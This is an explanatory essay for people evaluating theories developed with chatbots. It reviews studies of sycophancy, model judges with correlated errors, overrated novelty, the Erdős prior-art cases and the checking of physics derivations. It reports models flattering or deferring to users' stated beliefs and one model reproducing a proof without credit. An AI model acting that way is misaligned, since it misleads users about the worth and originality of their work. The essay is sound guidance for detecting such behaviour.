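Hiding the author's identity seems to help less than asking a neutral question. For *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships and health, and turned each into matching assertions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy. Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Assertions phrased with "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than plain statements.

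The researchers tried three remedies. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped slightly. Telling the model not to be sycophantic helped more, and rewriting the assertion as a question first helped most, especially when a separate model did the rewriting and the answering model never saw the original. The first remedy is a weak version of presenting an idea as a stranger's, because it still tells the model that the belief is the user's. Because the questions had no agreed answers, the researchers could measure how much the models deferred to the user, but not whether they became more accurate.

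Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how accurately 14 open-weight models answered about 42,000 factual questions when each came with a right or wrong opinion in one of 21 phrasings. The phrasing that reduced accuracy most was "we think," which presents the opinion as shared between user and model. When the opinion was wrong, this phrasing cut accuracy from 57 to 28 percent. Someone who has developed a theory with a chatbot will easily slip into similar wording, such as "our theory."

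Attributing a wrong opinion to an unnamed expert cut accuracy by 16 points, so an author who presents an idea as a professor's work may get a less accurate assessment. Attributing the opinion to ChatGPT reduced accuracy less, but correct opinions attributed to ChatGPT also helped less. Users' claims about their own expertise made almost no difference. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) offers an explanation. Prompts that claimed different levels of expertise produced overlapping patterns inside the models, which suggests that the models did not distinguish between those levels.

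A question can still sway a model's answer by revealing what the user prefers. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Stating a choice before the question ("I've settled on Luna") raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. Many recent models agree less readily with questions that end in "right?", but they still agreed with a preference stated outright. Tentative wording didn't reduce agreement either, as "maybe?" drew about 27 points more agreement than "right?".

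The three studies support the same advice, although cat names are a very different subject from quantum gravity. The document should contain no "we," no expert's endorsement and no hint of the hoped-for answer. A suitable request is "Which steps in this argument, if any, are wrong?"

### Measuring the model with controls

None of these experiments used new theories of physics, so an author cannot look up how well a prompt works on such theories. The author can measure this by sending the same prompt with documents of known quality, each in a fresh session.

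| Document | Bad sign |
|---|---|
| The opposite claim, argued equally well | The model endorses both claims |
| A false idea in a similar style | The model endorses it |
| A sound but little-known result in a similar style | The model rejects it |
| A copy of the idea with a planted error | The model misses the error |

Famous mistakes make poor controls because the model may recognize them and recall that they are wrong without assessing the argument. An obscure false theory, or one written for the test by a different model, works better. Sound results are also necessary as controls, because otherwise a model that rejects everything would look like an excellent critic.

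If the model endorses nine of ten sound documents and six of ten false ones, its likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, so its approval is very weak evidence. If it endorses none of the ten false ones, the calculated ratio is infinite, but ten documents are too few to establish that. A model that endorses 26 percent of false ideas would still reject ten in a row about one time in twenty. With 26 percent as a cautious estimate, the ratio is about 3.5, and the model's approval would raise an idea's chance of being sound from 1 percent to 3.4 percent. To show with similar confidence that a model endorses fewer than 1 in 100 false ideas, it would have to reject about 300 false documents in a row.

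Planting an error in a document tests whether a model reads closely enough to find faults. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. An author should therefore ask separately what is missing from the document. For a new theory, that might be the units of a quantity or a comparison with existing data.

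Litvak did not check how many of the reported problems were real. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some that did not match a planted error may still have been correct, since the original papers had faults of their own. A person without training in the field would struggle to tell which comments were right. A language model did the scoring, and Litvak only spot-checked it.

Other tests found lower detection rates. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 identified 39.1 percent of inserted errors that undermined a paper's main claims, even though it could name ten suspect passages per paper. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) mentioned the planted logical error in 27 percent of 115 papers. That system uses a small model and writes a general review, so its score is weak evidence of what a leading model can do when asked to find errors. Some of the errors appeared in its working notes but not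 in its final review, which is a good reason to ask for every concern, including minor ones.

### How models test a hypothesis

An author may also ask a model to think of tests for the idea. By default, models tend to choose tests that the idea will pass. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Wason's number task to eleven models, counting a model run both with and without written-out reasoning as two. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its guess at the hidden rule, proposed a triple of numbers and learned whether the triple fit the rule. Every model proposed more triples that fit its guess than triples that broke it. Success rates ranged from 6 to 73 percent of games, and models that tried to break their guesses more often tended to succeed more often.

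Among the six models that wrote out their reasoning, two prompts borrowed from research on people raised the average success rate from 42 to about 56 percent. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick one property of the last triple and propose a triple that is opposite in that respect. "Dual-Goal" asks for two complementary rules, named DAX and MED as in the experiment that Klayman and Ha described. The other five models rose from 19 to 25 percent with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13 percent with Dual-Goal. In a second task, working out which objects switch on a machine, Think-in-Opposites raised the reasoning models' average from 52 to 62 percent and left the others unchanged.

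*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used categories instead of numbers. A model saw three items that fit a hidden rule, such as three vertebrates when the rule was "animals," and had 20 turns to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded in 75 percent of 100 games, and only 27 percent of its tests were positive. Models without extended reasoning used positive tests 66 to 82 percent of the time, and the best of them won 41 percent of its games. The researchers estimated that the odds of winning a game with only positive tests were about one-sixtieth of the odds with none.

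The researchers built the games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow, as in Wason's original task. The result therefore shows that many models fail to change strategy when positive tests stop being informative. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show positive tests are always bad, and they criticize Jhaveri's group for not tracking how each guess related to the true rule.

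When models failed, they often focused on superficial patterns, such as all the words starting with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such rule in 92 percent of the games it lost. This resembles finding meaning in coincidences among the constants of nature, although neither study tested models on physics.

Both prompts are easy to adapt to a theory. After the model suggests a test, the author can ask for another that differs in one important respect, and ask what the accepted theory predicts for each test.

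### Why three models are not three witnesses

Asking several models can provide stronger evidence than asking one if their assessments are independent. Suppose each of three models endorses 80 percent of good ideas and 20 percent of bad ones. With independent assessments, all three endorse a good idea with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a bad one with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Endorsement by all three then has a likelihood ratio of 64, which raises an idea's chance of being right from 1 percent to 39 percent.

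Now suppose that 15 percent of bad ideas mislead all three models, perhaps because they learned the same misleading pattern from similar text. Each model still endorses 20 percent of bad ideas overall, so it looks as reliable as before. But all three now endorse a bad idea about 15 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio falls to 3.4 and the probability that the idea is good rises only to about 3 percent.

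Real models do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers on 400 test items. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

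$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The three models had $\bar\rho=0.56$, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors were about as correlated as those of models from a single company.

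Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found that together they gave about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. According to the formula for effective votes, adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while 99.99 percent would be expected from independent judges. Kohli scored answers against the majority view of 100 people, and the sentences were often ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with that majority.

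These were short tasks with known answers, and the correlation on speculative theories could be higher or lower, but the same mechanism applies to them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model that grades another's answer will mark it correct if it makes the same mistake itself. For example, three models missed a flaw in a paper by the physicist Stephen Hsu.

Several models are much more useful for finding faults than for voting. In Litvak's test, combining the output of every system raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, while running the same model three times found no additional errors. Unlike a vote of approval, a specific objection gives the author something to check, such as whether the units in the third equation match, so it can be decisive even if only one model raises it.

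### What specialists know, and how to reach them

Some errors are obvious only to people who know a field well. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, invented a discovery by LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, in which a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 were spiraling together. He asked a panel of models to write it up for a journal. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one or two identified the problem that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None identified that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect. The models might have done better if he had asked them to look for errors, but a person whose theory rests on a mistaken premise often asks for a write-up too.

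The main part of the study used viXra, an online archive of papers outside the scientific mainstream. The team set up two custom versions of ChatGPT 5.1, gave each ten viXra papers, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. One set was about gravitational waves, and the other was about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism and whose value no accepted theory explains. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every question, while the custom versions scored between 0 and 2.

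The low scores are unsurprising because the chatbots followed their instructions. The more worrying result is that the team's non-physicists could not tell good answers from bad without help, though nobody tested readers outside the team. When asked whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, the altered chatbot said yes and listed ten derivations, including ones from sphere packing, knots, chaos theory and the golden ratio, as though they supported one another. One derivation gives 136.85 for the inverse of the constant, but the measured value is 137.036, which physicists know to about ten digits.

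Filling a chatbot's project folder with notes on a theory creates a milder version of the same arrangement, so the fresh session should not have access to that folder.

Collins and colleagues argue that specialists also know what not to read. Through years of working face to face with other scientists, they learn whose claims to trust, and they reject fringe papers with little deliberation. A model learns from text and lacks that experience. This fairly describes how specialists save time, but it also means they may pass over a good idea from an unknown author without weighing its argument.

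Few people can judge a particular idea. 4 gravitons' *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong* (2026), a blog post by a former physicist who is now a science journalist, explains that researchers specialize in particular methods and goals within a subfield. The people who can assess an idea are pursuing the same goal or using the same methods for something else. One can find them by reading recent papers on the exact problem and noting who wrote them. The blogger argues that somebody who cares about the subject will have read these papers already.

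The title of *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* rests on the same reasoning. Writing to the wrong person suggests that the sender doesn't read the field's papers and is therefore more likely to have been taken in by nonsense. This doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but a specialist with a full inbox has little else to go on. The post, by eggsyntax, adds that scientists are now flooded with claimed breakthroughs, and that a long explanation of an idea's importance makes them less likely to take it seriously.

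For those who do write to specialists, eggsyntax recommends including the shortest and clearest version of the hypothesis, a brief account of the tests it has passed with links to the data and analysis, and one sentence on why it matters. They should also link to the fresh-session assessment so that others can repeat it. One commenter on the post thought people could approach specialists earlier, by politely emailing them one or two results and asking what to do next. Either way, a narrow question about one equation or measurement is easier to answer than a request to judge a whole theory.

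Going to the press first does not avoid the need to convince specialists. According to 4 gravitons, editors won't publish a story about a result unless the science journalist finds an independent expert who will speak well of the result.

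## Checking whether the idea is new

A specialist who ignores a theory may have recognized it as one published decades ago. The theory's author can often find this out without help by searching for prior art, which is earlier work that contains the idea, possibly under another name. It makes sense to search before checking the derivation, because an earlier paper may already include it, along with other people's objections.

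### What "new" can mean

An idea is new to the user if the user has never come across it, and new in wording if only the names are new. It is new in combination if it joins known parts in a way nobody has before. It is new in content if it includes a claim, mechanism or method that no earlier work contains. A user who works out alone that gravity weakens with the square of the distance has an idea that is new to them. Calling it "radial dilution" makes it new in wording too, but its content is not new, because Newton published the law in 1687.

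Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, use a five-grade scale with similar distinctions. Grade 1 is for ideas whose every aspect exists in earlier work, grade 2 for minor variations, grade 3 for new combinations of known approaches, grade 4 for ideas with new aspects, and grade 5 for ideas that may also open up new research directions.

A chatbot may be right that an idea is original even when its originality matters little. A thousand scientific concepts can form about 166 million groups of three, far more than scientists have written papers about, so a theory that combines three at random is probably new. A combination becomes interesting when it explains or predicts something that its parts do not.

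### Why models overstate novelty

A model that doesn't search the literature has only the text in front of it and what it retained from training. A fluent description of a gap in existing research reads the same whether or not the gap exists. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested how far this misleads models in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. Their RQ-Bench benchmark contains 1,434 research questions that a model reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. They gave six models the earlier work behind each question and had each model write five questions of its own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then compared the best of the five with the question from the original paper.

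On non-obviousness, the judges preferred GPT-5.5's question in 44.5 and 43.3 percent of cases when they graded each question separately, with ties in most of the rest. When they saw the questions side by side, those figures rose to 79.3 and 53.3 percent. Two human experts compared questions for 50 randomly chosen cases without knowing which were which, and they reached the opposite verdict:

| Who judged | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Authors' question less obvious | Tie |
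|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |

Comparing the model's best of five questions with a single one favors the model, but the experts also saw the best of five and still preferred the authors' questions. There were only two experts, and they agreed in only 60 percent of cases. They found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow and too closely tied to the papers it had read. The judges could detect this when asked about it directly. On a scale from 0 to 3 for staying too close to one source, Gemini gave GPT-5.5's questions an average of 1.35 and the authors' questions 0.47. An author may therefore learn more by asking "Which paper is this idea closest to, and what does the idea add?" than by asking how novel the idea is.

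Giving a model the earlier work doesn't make its verdict reliable either. Schopf and Färber's benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023, graded according to the reviewers' novelty scores. Seven models judged 277 of these ideas, each presented with the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers. The models' explanations resembled the reviewers' and covered roughly 86 to 90 percent of the points that reviewers had made about what was already known. But no model correctly identified any of the 15 ideas with the lowest grade, "not novel."

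The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy that weights the five grades equally, while random guessing would score about 18. Its grades were off by 0.93 on average, compared with 0.86 for answering "somewhat novel" every time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the reviewers' scores mixed novelty with significance, which may explain part of the disagreement. Authors can use a model's list of what is already known and ignore its grade.

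Newer models are better at judging the general quality of ideas. In *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 correctly identified, in 82 percent of 269 pairs, the paper that reviewers had rated higher, compared with 55 percent for GPT-4o. The models' judgments matched those of human experts on 71 to 79 percent of another 100 pairs. These comparisons covered overall quality, contribution and soundness but not novelty. To score novelty, Wang and colleagues gave 70 percent of the weight to an idea's similarity to papers found by a search and 30 percent to the model's own estimate. They also warn that model judges tend to favor ideas described in more detail, which would help a theory that a chatbot has expanded to 40 pages.

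People can overrate novelty too when they read only a proposal. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, expert reviewers rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than proposals written by human experts. For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from both groups, and reviewers scored the results. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.05 points for novelty and 1.98 overall, while the human ideas' scores fell by 0.01 and 0.63. This shows that the AI ideas' apparent novelty partly disappeared once reviewers had finished work to examine, but it doesn't show that the ideas were copies.

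In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents had borrowed from earlier work and to look for the sources. Of 50 documents, 24 percent received one of the two highest similarity scores, meaning that the method matched existing work step by step or took a significant part from two or three papers without credit. This figure counts only cases that the earlier papers' authors confirmed. Including cases where those authors could not be reached raises it to 36 percent. The confirmation matters because telling experts to expect copying may have made them see too much of it. The models that wrote these documents are now old, so the percentage is weak evidence about current ones.

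One of the copies came from the 2024 study, whose reviewers had not noticed the copying. The proposal's "resonance graph" was a new name for an existing paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. This kind of renaming is very common when a chatbot helps develop a theory, because it coins names for the user's concepts and then treats the concepts as new.

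Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could find the source. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognized the copying about 89 percent of the time when they received a proposal together with its source. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, GPT-4o succeeded in 68.5 percent of cases and Claude in 51.3 percent. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and the research tool OpenScholar caught none of the 36 proposals they were given.

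A failed search is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an idea has a 90 percent chance of having appeared before, and a search finds earlier work 70 percent of the time when it exists. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the idea has appeared before is still

$$\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.1\times1}\approx 73\%$$

A chatbot that reports "I found no prior work on this" can easily leave the user thinking that the chance is close to zero.

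These problems are worse in sparse and speculative fields. A model has fewer similar papers to compare an idea with, so it depends more on how the author describes it. People who build speculative theories coin their own terms, and no experiment forces them to settle on shared ones, so one idea may exist under several names. Earlier work is also harder to find. If a search would find it 30 percent of the time, a failed search lowers the chance that earlier work exists in the example from 90 to 86 percent.

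A question can also look open because hardly anyone has examined it. *OEIS Open* (2026), a set of unproved conjectures about number sequences, warns that most of them have probably received little attention. For 47 percent of the conjectures, the sequence's encyclopedia entry lists no links or references. In physics, someone with a new formula for the fine-structure constant may find nothing like it in the journals, but the chatbot that Collins and colleagues supplied with viXra papers listed ten such derivations.

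Most of these studies of novelty judgment come from computer science, where papers are recent, plentiful and mostly about methods. Physicists share more notation, which may make earlier work easier to find, but they have many more years of papers to search.

### The Erdős problems

A well-documented case of experts mistaking old results for new ones comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems in his papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (Howlett, 2026) recounts how, in October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT a problem that was listed as open but looked too easy, and ChatGPT pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used GPT-5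 to find published solutions to nine more.

Sellke's announcement said the ten problems were "listed as open." Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom replied by calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation," because GPT-5 had found references that solved them. Weil deleted his post.

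The false claim of novelty came from a person who took "open" to mean unsolved. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that "open" on Bloom's site meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched for a solution online and failed to find it. The prompts asked GPT-5 to look for existing solutions, and it supplied generally accurate references. Many of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, but their account agrees with Bloom's correction. It is also fuller than the one in Olson (2025), *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, and does not support Olson's claim that GPT-5 had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own.

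Those searches failed for reasons that apply equally to physics. Problem 515 concerns an entire function $f$, which is one given by a power series that converges everywhere, and excludes polynomials. It asks whether there is always a path $\gamma$ to infinity along which

$$\int_\gamma |f(z)|^{-\lambda}\,dz$$

is finite for every positive $\lambda$. A 1984 paper had settled a more general question about integrals of $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is any subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the center of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. Setting $F=\lambda\log|f|$ turns $e^{-F}$ into $|f|^{-\lambda}$, so the paper answers Erdős's question. But it mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, and a search for the words in the problem would probably have missed it. The researchers also had to check that the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allowed for points where $f$ is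 zero and its logarithm runs to minus infinity.

The solution to Problem 1043 was in a brief side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Even someone who published a review of the 1961 paper had overlooked it.

More often, a user has a model solve a problem and assumes the solution is new. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Barreto, who had now made this mistake twice, asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397 had appeared on China's 2012 selection test for the International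 Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2026, Tao wrote that for most of the problems AI had solved by then, someone later found a solution in the literature.

Experts in the exact subject make the same mistake. Bubeck and colleagues describe how two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that they had wondered about for years. After several wrong arguments, it gave them an elegant proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without naming the source. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session, "Do you know anything about the following question?", it named Alon's paper. This is a single case, and the person asking already knew about the paper. But it shows that a model can fail to credit a source while solving a problem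 and still name it when asked about earlier work.

Howlett reports that Fields Medalist Martin Hairer contributed a problem he thought was unpublished to a test of AI, but had overlooked a partial proof on his own old website. In physics, Stephen Hsu also overlooked a 35-year-old result in the paper whose flaw three models missed.

AI has also solved problems that really were open. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians commented on the proof and its importance. A model's result can therefore be new or old, and the result alone won't show which. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that even a proof that a computer has checked line by line shows only that the statement follows. Bloom, who co-wrote the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*, warns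 in it that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

### How to search

A person without specialist training can carry out most of a good search with a model's help:

1. Break the idea into separate claims and restate each in standard terms. In a fresh session, ask a model to remove every invented name and list the terms that specialists in different fields would use.
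2. Search for the equations, in symbols and in words, and for the consequences. Two theories with different vocabularies may predict the same measurable effect.
3. Ask "Who has done this?" instead of "Is this new?" A model that wants to please can answer the second question with praise, but it has to answer the first with a name, which the author can check.
4. Open every paper the model cites. It may not say what the model reports, and some models still invent citations.
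5. Follow citations both ways. The reference list leads to older work, and the "cited by" list in Google Scholar or INSPIRE, a database of particle physics papers, leads to newer work.
6. Record the date, the tools, the exact search terms, the closest match and how the idea differs from it.

Asking a model for a general review does not replace the third step. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and focus less on novelty than expert reviews do.

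Suppose someone has developed a theory called the Chronoweave with a chatbot. In this theory, reality is a web of tiny moments, each tied to the moments it can influence. The size of any region of space and time is the number of moments in it. Because this number is slightly random, empty space has a little energy. The ties also weaken with age, so this energy slowly fades. The chatbot calls the theory a new foundation for physics.

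In standard terms, the moments are events, and the ties form a partial order, which specifies which events can affect which others. If $\ell$ is the smallest possible length, a region with $N$ events has four-dimensional volume $V=N\ell^4$. Searching for "discrete spacetime" and "partial order" quickly leads to causal set theory, which Luca Bombelli, Joohan Lee, David Meyer and Rafael Sorkin proposed in 1987. Reviews of the field trace similar ideas to Jan Myrheim in 1978 and Gerard 't Hooft in 1979.

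The claim about energy looks more promising. A random count of $N$ events typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, which suggests a cosmological constant (a measure of the energy of empty space) of about $1/\sqrt{V}$ in Planck units, the natural units of quantum gravity. The observable universe has a volume of roughly $10^{244}$ in these units, so the estimate is $10^{-122}$. This is close to the measured value, and a chatbot could easily present the match as a striking confirmation. Searching for the consequence with terms such as "cosmological constant," "fluctuations" and "spacetime volume" shows that Sorkin had made the same argument by the early 1990s, before astronomers discovered in 1998 that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Following the citations forward leads to a 2004 paper on "everpresent Λ," a name that would be hard to guess from "Chronoweave."

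The author's record might look like this:

| Part of the theory | Closest earlier work | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Moments tied by influence | Causal set theory, 1987, with forerunners in 1978 and 1979 | Wording |
| Size is the number of moments | Causal set theory, 1987 | Wording |
| Random counts give empty space energy | Sorkin, by the early 1990s; "everpresent Λ," 2004 | Wording |
| Ties weaken with age, so the energy fades | Many theories of changing dark energy, but no clear match | Unknown |

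The last part seems original mainly because it is vague. Physicists have proposed many theories in which dark energy changes over time, and nobody can say whether one of them matches until the author specifies what it means for a tie to weaken and how fast that happens. Once the author has an equation, they can search the literature for it.

The search was still worthwhile because the author now knows the theory's standard name, the objections to it, and which specialists work on it. The author can write to one of them with a narrow question about the weakening ties.

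If a search for the new equation finds nothing, the author should report only that. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a good example. It names the forum user who looked for an earlier solution and notes that this person had often found one for other problems AI was said to have solved. It states that no earlier solution had turned up by the date of writing, but that one might still exist.

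## Checking the derivation against known physics

Once the Chronoweave's author asks how fast the energy of empty space fades, a chatbot will readily supply an equation, such as

$$\rho(t)=\rho_0\,e^{-t}$$

where $\rho$ is the energy density of empty space, $\rho_0$ is its starting value and $t$ is the time since the Big Bang. The author can check an equation like this against known physics before looking for any new data. The cheapest check takes minutes and the most expensive may take weeks, so it makes sense to do them in order of cost.

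### Five checks, cheapest first

The first check is on units. An exponent has to be a pure number, but $t$ is a time, so the equation gives different answers in different units. With $t$ in seconds, the energy is practically gone two minutes after the Big Bang. With $t$ in billions of years, about a millionth of it remains today. Writing $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time the fading takes, fixes this and exposes a free parameter, a number the author can adjust to fit the data. Physicists often choose units in which the speed of light equals 1, which hides such mistakes, so the author should ask for a version with every unit restored. Checking units cannot reveal a wrong pure number, such as a missing factor of 2.

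The next step is to check limiting cases. Wherever experiments have confirmed an accepted theory, a new theory must give nearly the same results. For example, Einstein's formula for the energy of motion turns into Newton's $\tfrac12 mv^2$ at low speeds. If $\tau$ is extremely long, the Chronoweave's energy barely fades, so all its equations should turn into those for constant dark energy. This one does, because $e^{-t/\tau}$ approaches 1.

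Conservation laws and symmetries take more work. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, energy that empty space does not exchange with anything else obeys

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}+3H(\rho+p)=0$$

where $H$ is the expansion rate of the universe and $p$ is the pressure of empty space. The standard theory has $p=-\rho$, which makes the bracket zero and the density constant. A chatbot that keeps $p=-\rho$ and also lets the energy fade has broken this law, unless it explains where the energy goes. Putting the fading into the equation gives the pressure that the theory needs instead:

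$$\frac{p}{\rho}=-1+\frac{1}{3H\tau}$$

The derivation also has to respect a symmetry of relativity. Observers moving at different speeds measure different times between the same two events, so the author has to define the "age" of a tie so that all observers agree on it.

Existing measurements can then rule out some values of $\tau$. Observations of supernovae and galaxies put the present ratio $p/\rho$ fairly close to −1. A $\tau$ of one billion years would make it nearly +4. Even a generous upper limit of −0.7 requires a $\tau$ of more than about 15 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, so the theory remains possible only if the fading is very slow.

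The check that takes the most work is a second derivation by someone who hasn't seen the first. The author gives a specialist, or a model in a fresh session, the assumptions and the question but not the answer. Using a different method helps more than using a different model, because models tend to make the same mistakes. One good method is to work out a small case by hand. For a web of four moments, the author can write down every tie, add up the energy and compare the total with the result from the general equation.

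### A sound equation that answered another question

A derivation can pass checks like these and still fail to answer the question its author asked. This happened in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), which passed peer review at *Physics Letters B*. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, set out to determine when a certain kind of change to quantum mechanics conflicts with relativity. He wrote in a blog post, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, that the main idea came from GPT-5.

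In quantum mechanics, a system's state contains everything anyone can know about the system, and an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes. The theory is linear because the Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state. In 1989, the physicist Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear theories, in which the Hamiltonian depends on the state.

Relativity has no universal "now." Observers who move differently divide spacetime into moments differently, and their predictions must agree. GPT-5 suggested using an equation by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger that lets time advance a little at one place and not elsewhere. Take two places, $x$ and $y$, too far apart for light to connect them. Advancing time at $x$ and then at $y$ must give the same state as advancing it at $y$ first:

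$$\left[\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(x)},\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(y)}\right]|\Psi\rangle=0$$

Here $|\Psi\rangle$ is the state, $\delta/\delta\sigma(x)$ is the effect of advancing time at $x$, and the square brackets stand for the difference between the two orders. Hsu split the Hamiltonian at each place into an ordinary part $H$ and a state-dependent part $N$, and found that the condition becomes

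$$[H_x+N_x,\;H_y+N_y]+i\hbar\,(\delta_yN_x-\delta_xN_y)=0$$

where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. The term $\delta_yN_x$ is the change in the state-dependent part at $x$ when time advances at $y$.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, examined what this condition tests. Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, started with three Hamiltonians that are all linear:

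$$H_1=\int d^3x\,O(x)$$

$$H_2=\int d^3x\,d^3y\,O(y)P(x)$$

$$H_3=\int d^4x\,d^4y\,G_R(x,y)\,O(y)P(x)$$

$O$ and $P$ are operators for quantities at a single point, such as the strength of a field. $H_1$ adds up contributions that each involve one point. $H_2$ links every point directly to distant points. $H_3$ links each point only to earlier points from which a signal no faster than light could have arrived, because $G_R$ is zero for all others. The three nonlinear theories in Hsu's paper are versions of these that contain $\langle O\rangle$, the average value of $O$ in the current state. In $H_2$ and $H_3$, this average replaces $O(y)$. In $H_1$, it multiplies $O(x)$, which gives $\int d^3x\,\langle O(x)\rangle O(x)$, the kind of theory Weinberg proposed.

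| What each point is linked to | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Only itself | Meets the condition | Meets the condition |
| Distant points | Violates it | Violates it |
| Points in its past | Violates it | Violates it |

The two columns are the same, so the condition cannot distinguish linear theories from nonlinear ones. It tests whether the Hamiltonian is local, meaning that each contribution to it involves only one point.

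The nonlinear theory that meets the condition is also one that physicists had rejected long before. Nicolas Gisin in 1990 and Joseph Polchinski in 1991 showed that such theories allow messages faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled particles, whose spins always turn out opposite when both people measure along the same line. Bob's particle has the Hamiltonian

$$H_B=\lambda\,\langle Z\rangle\,Z$$

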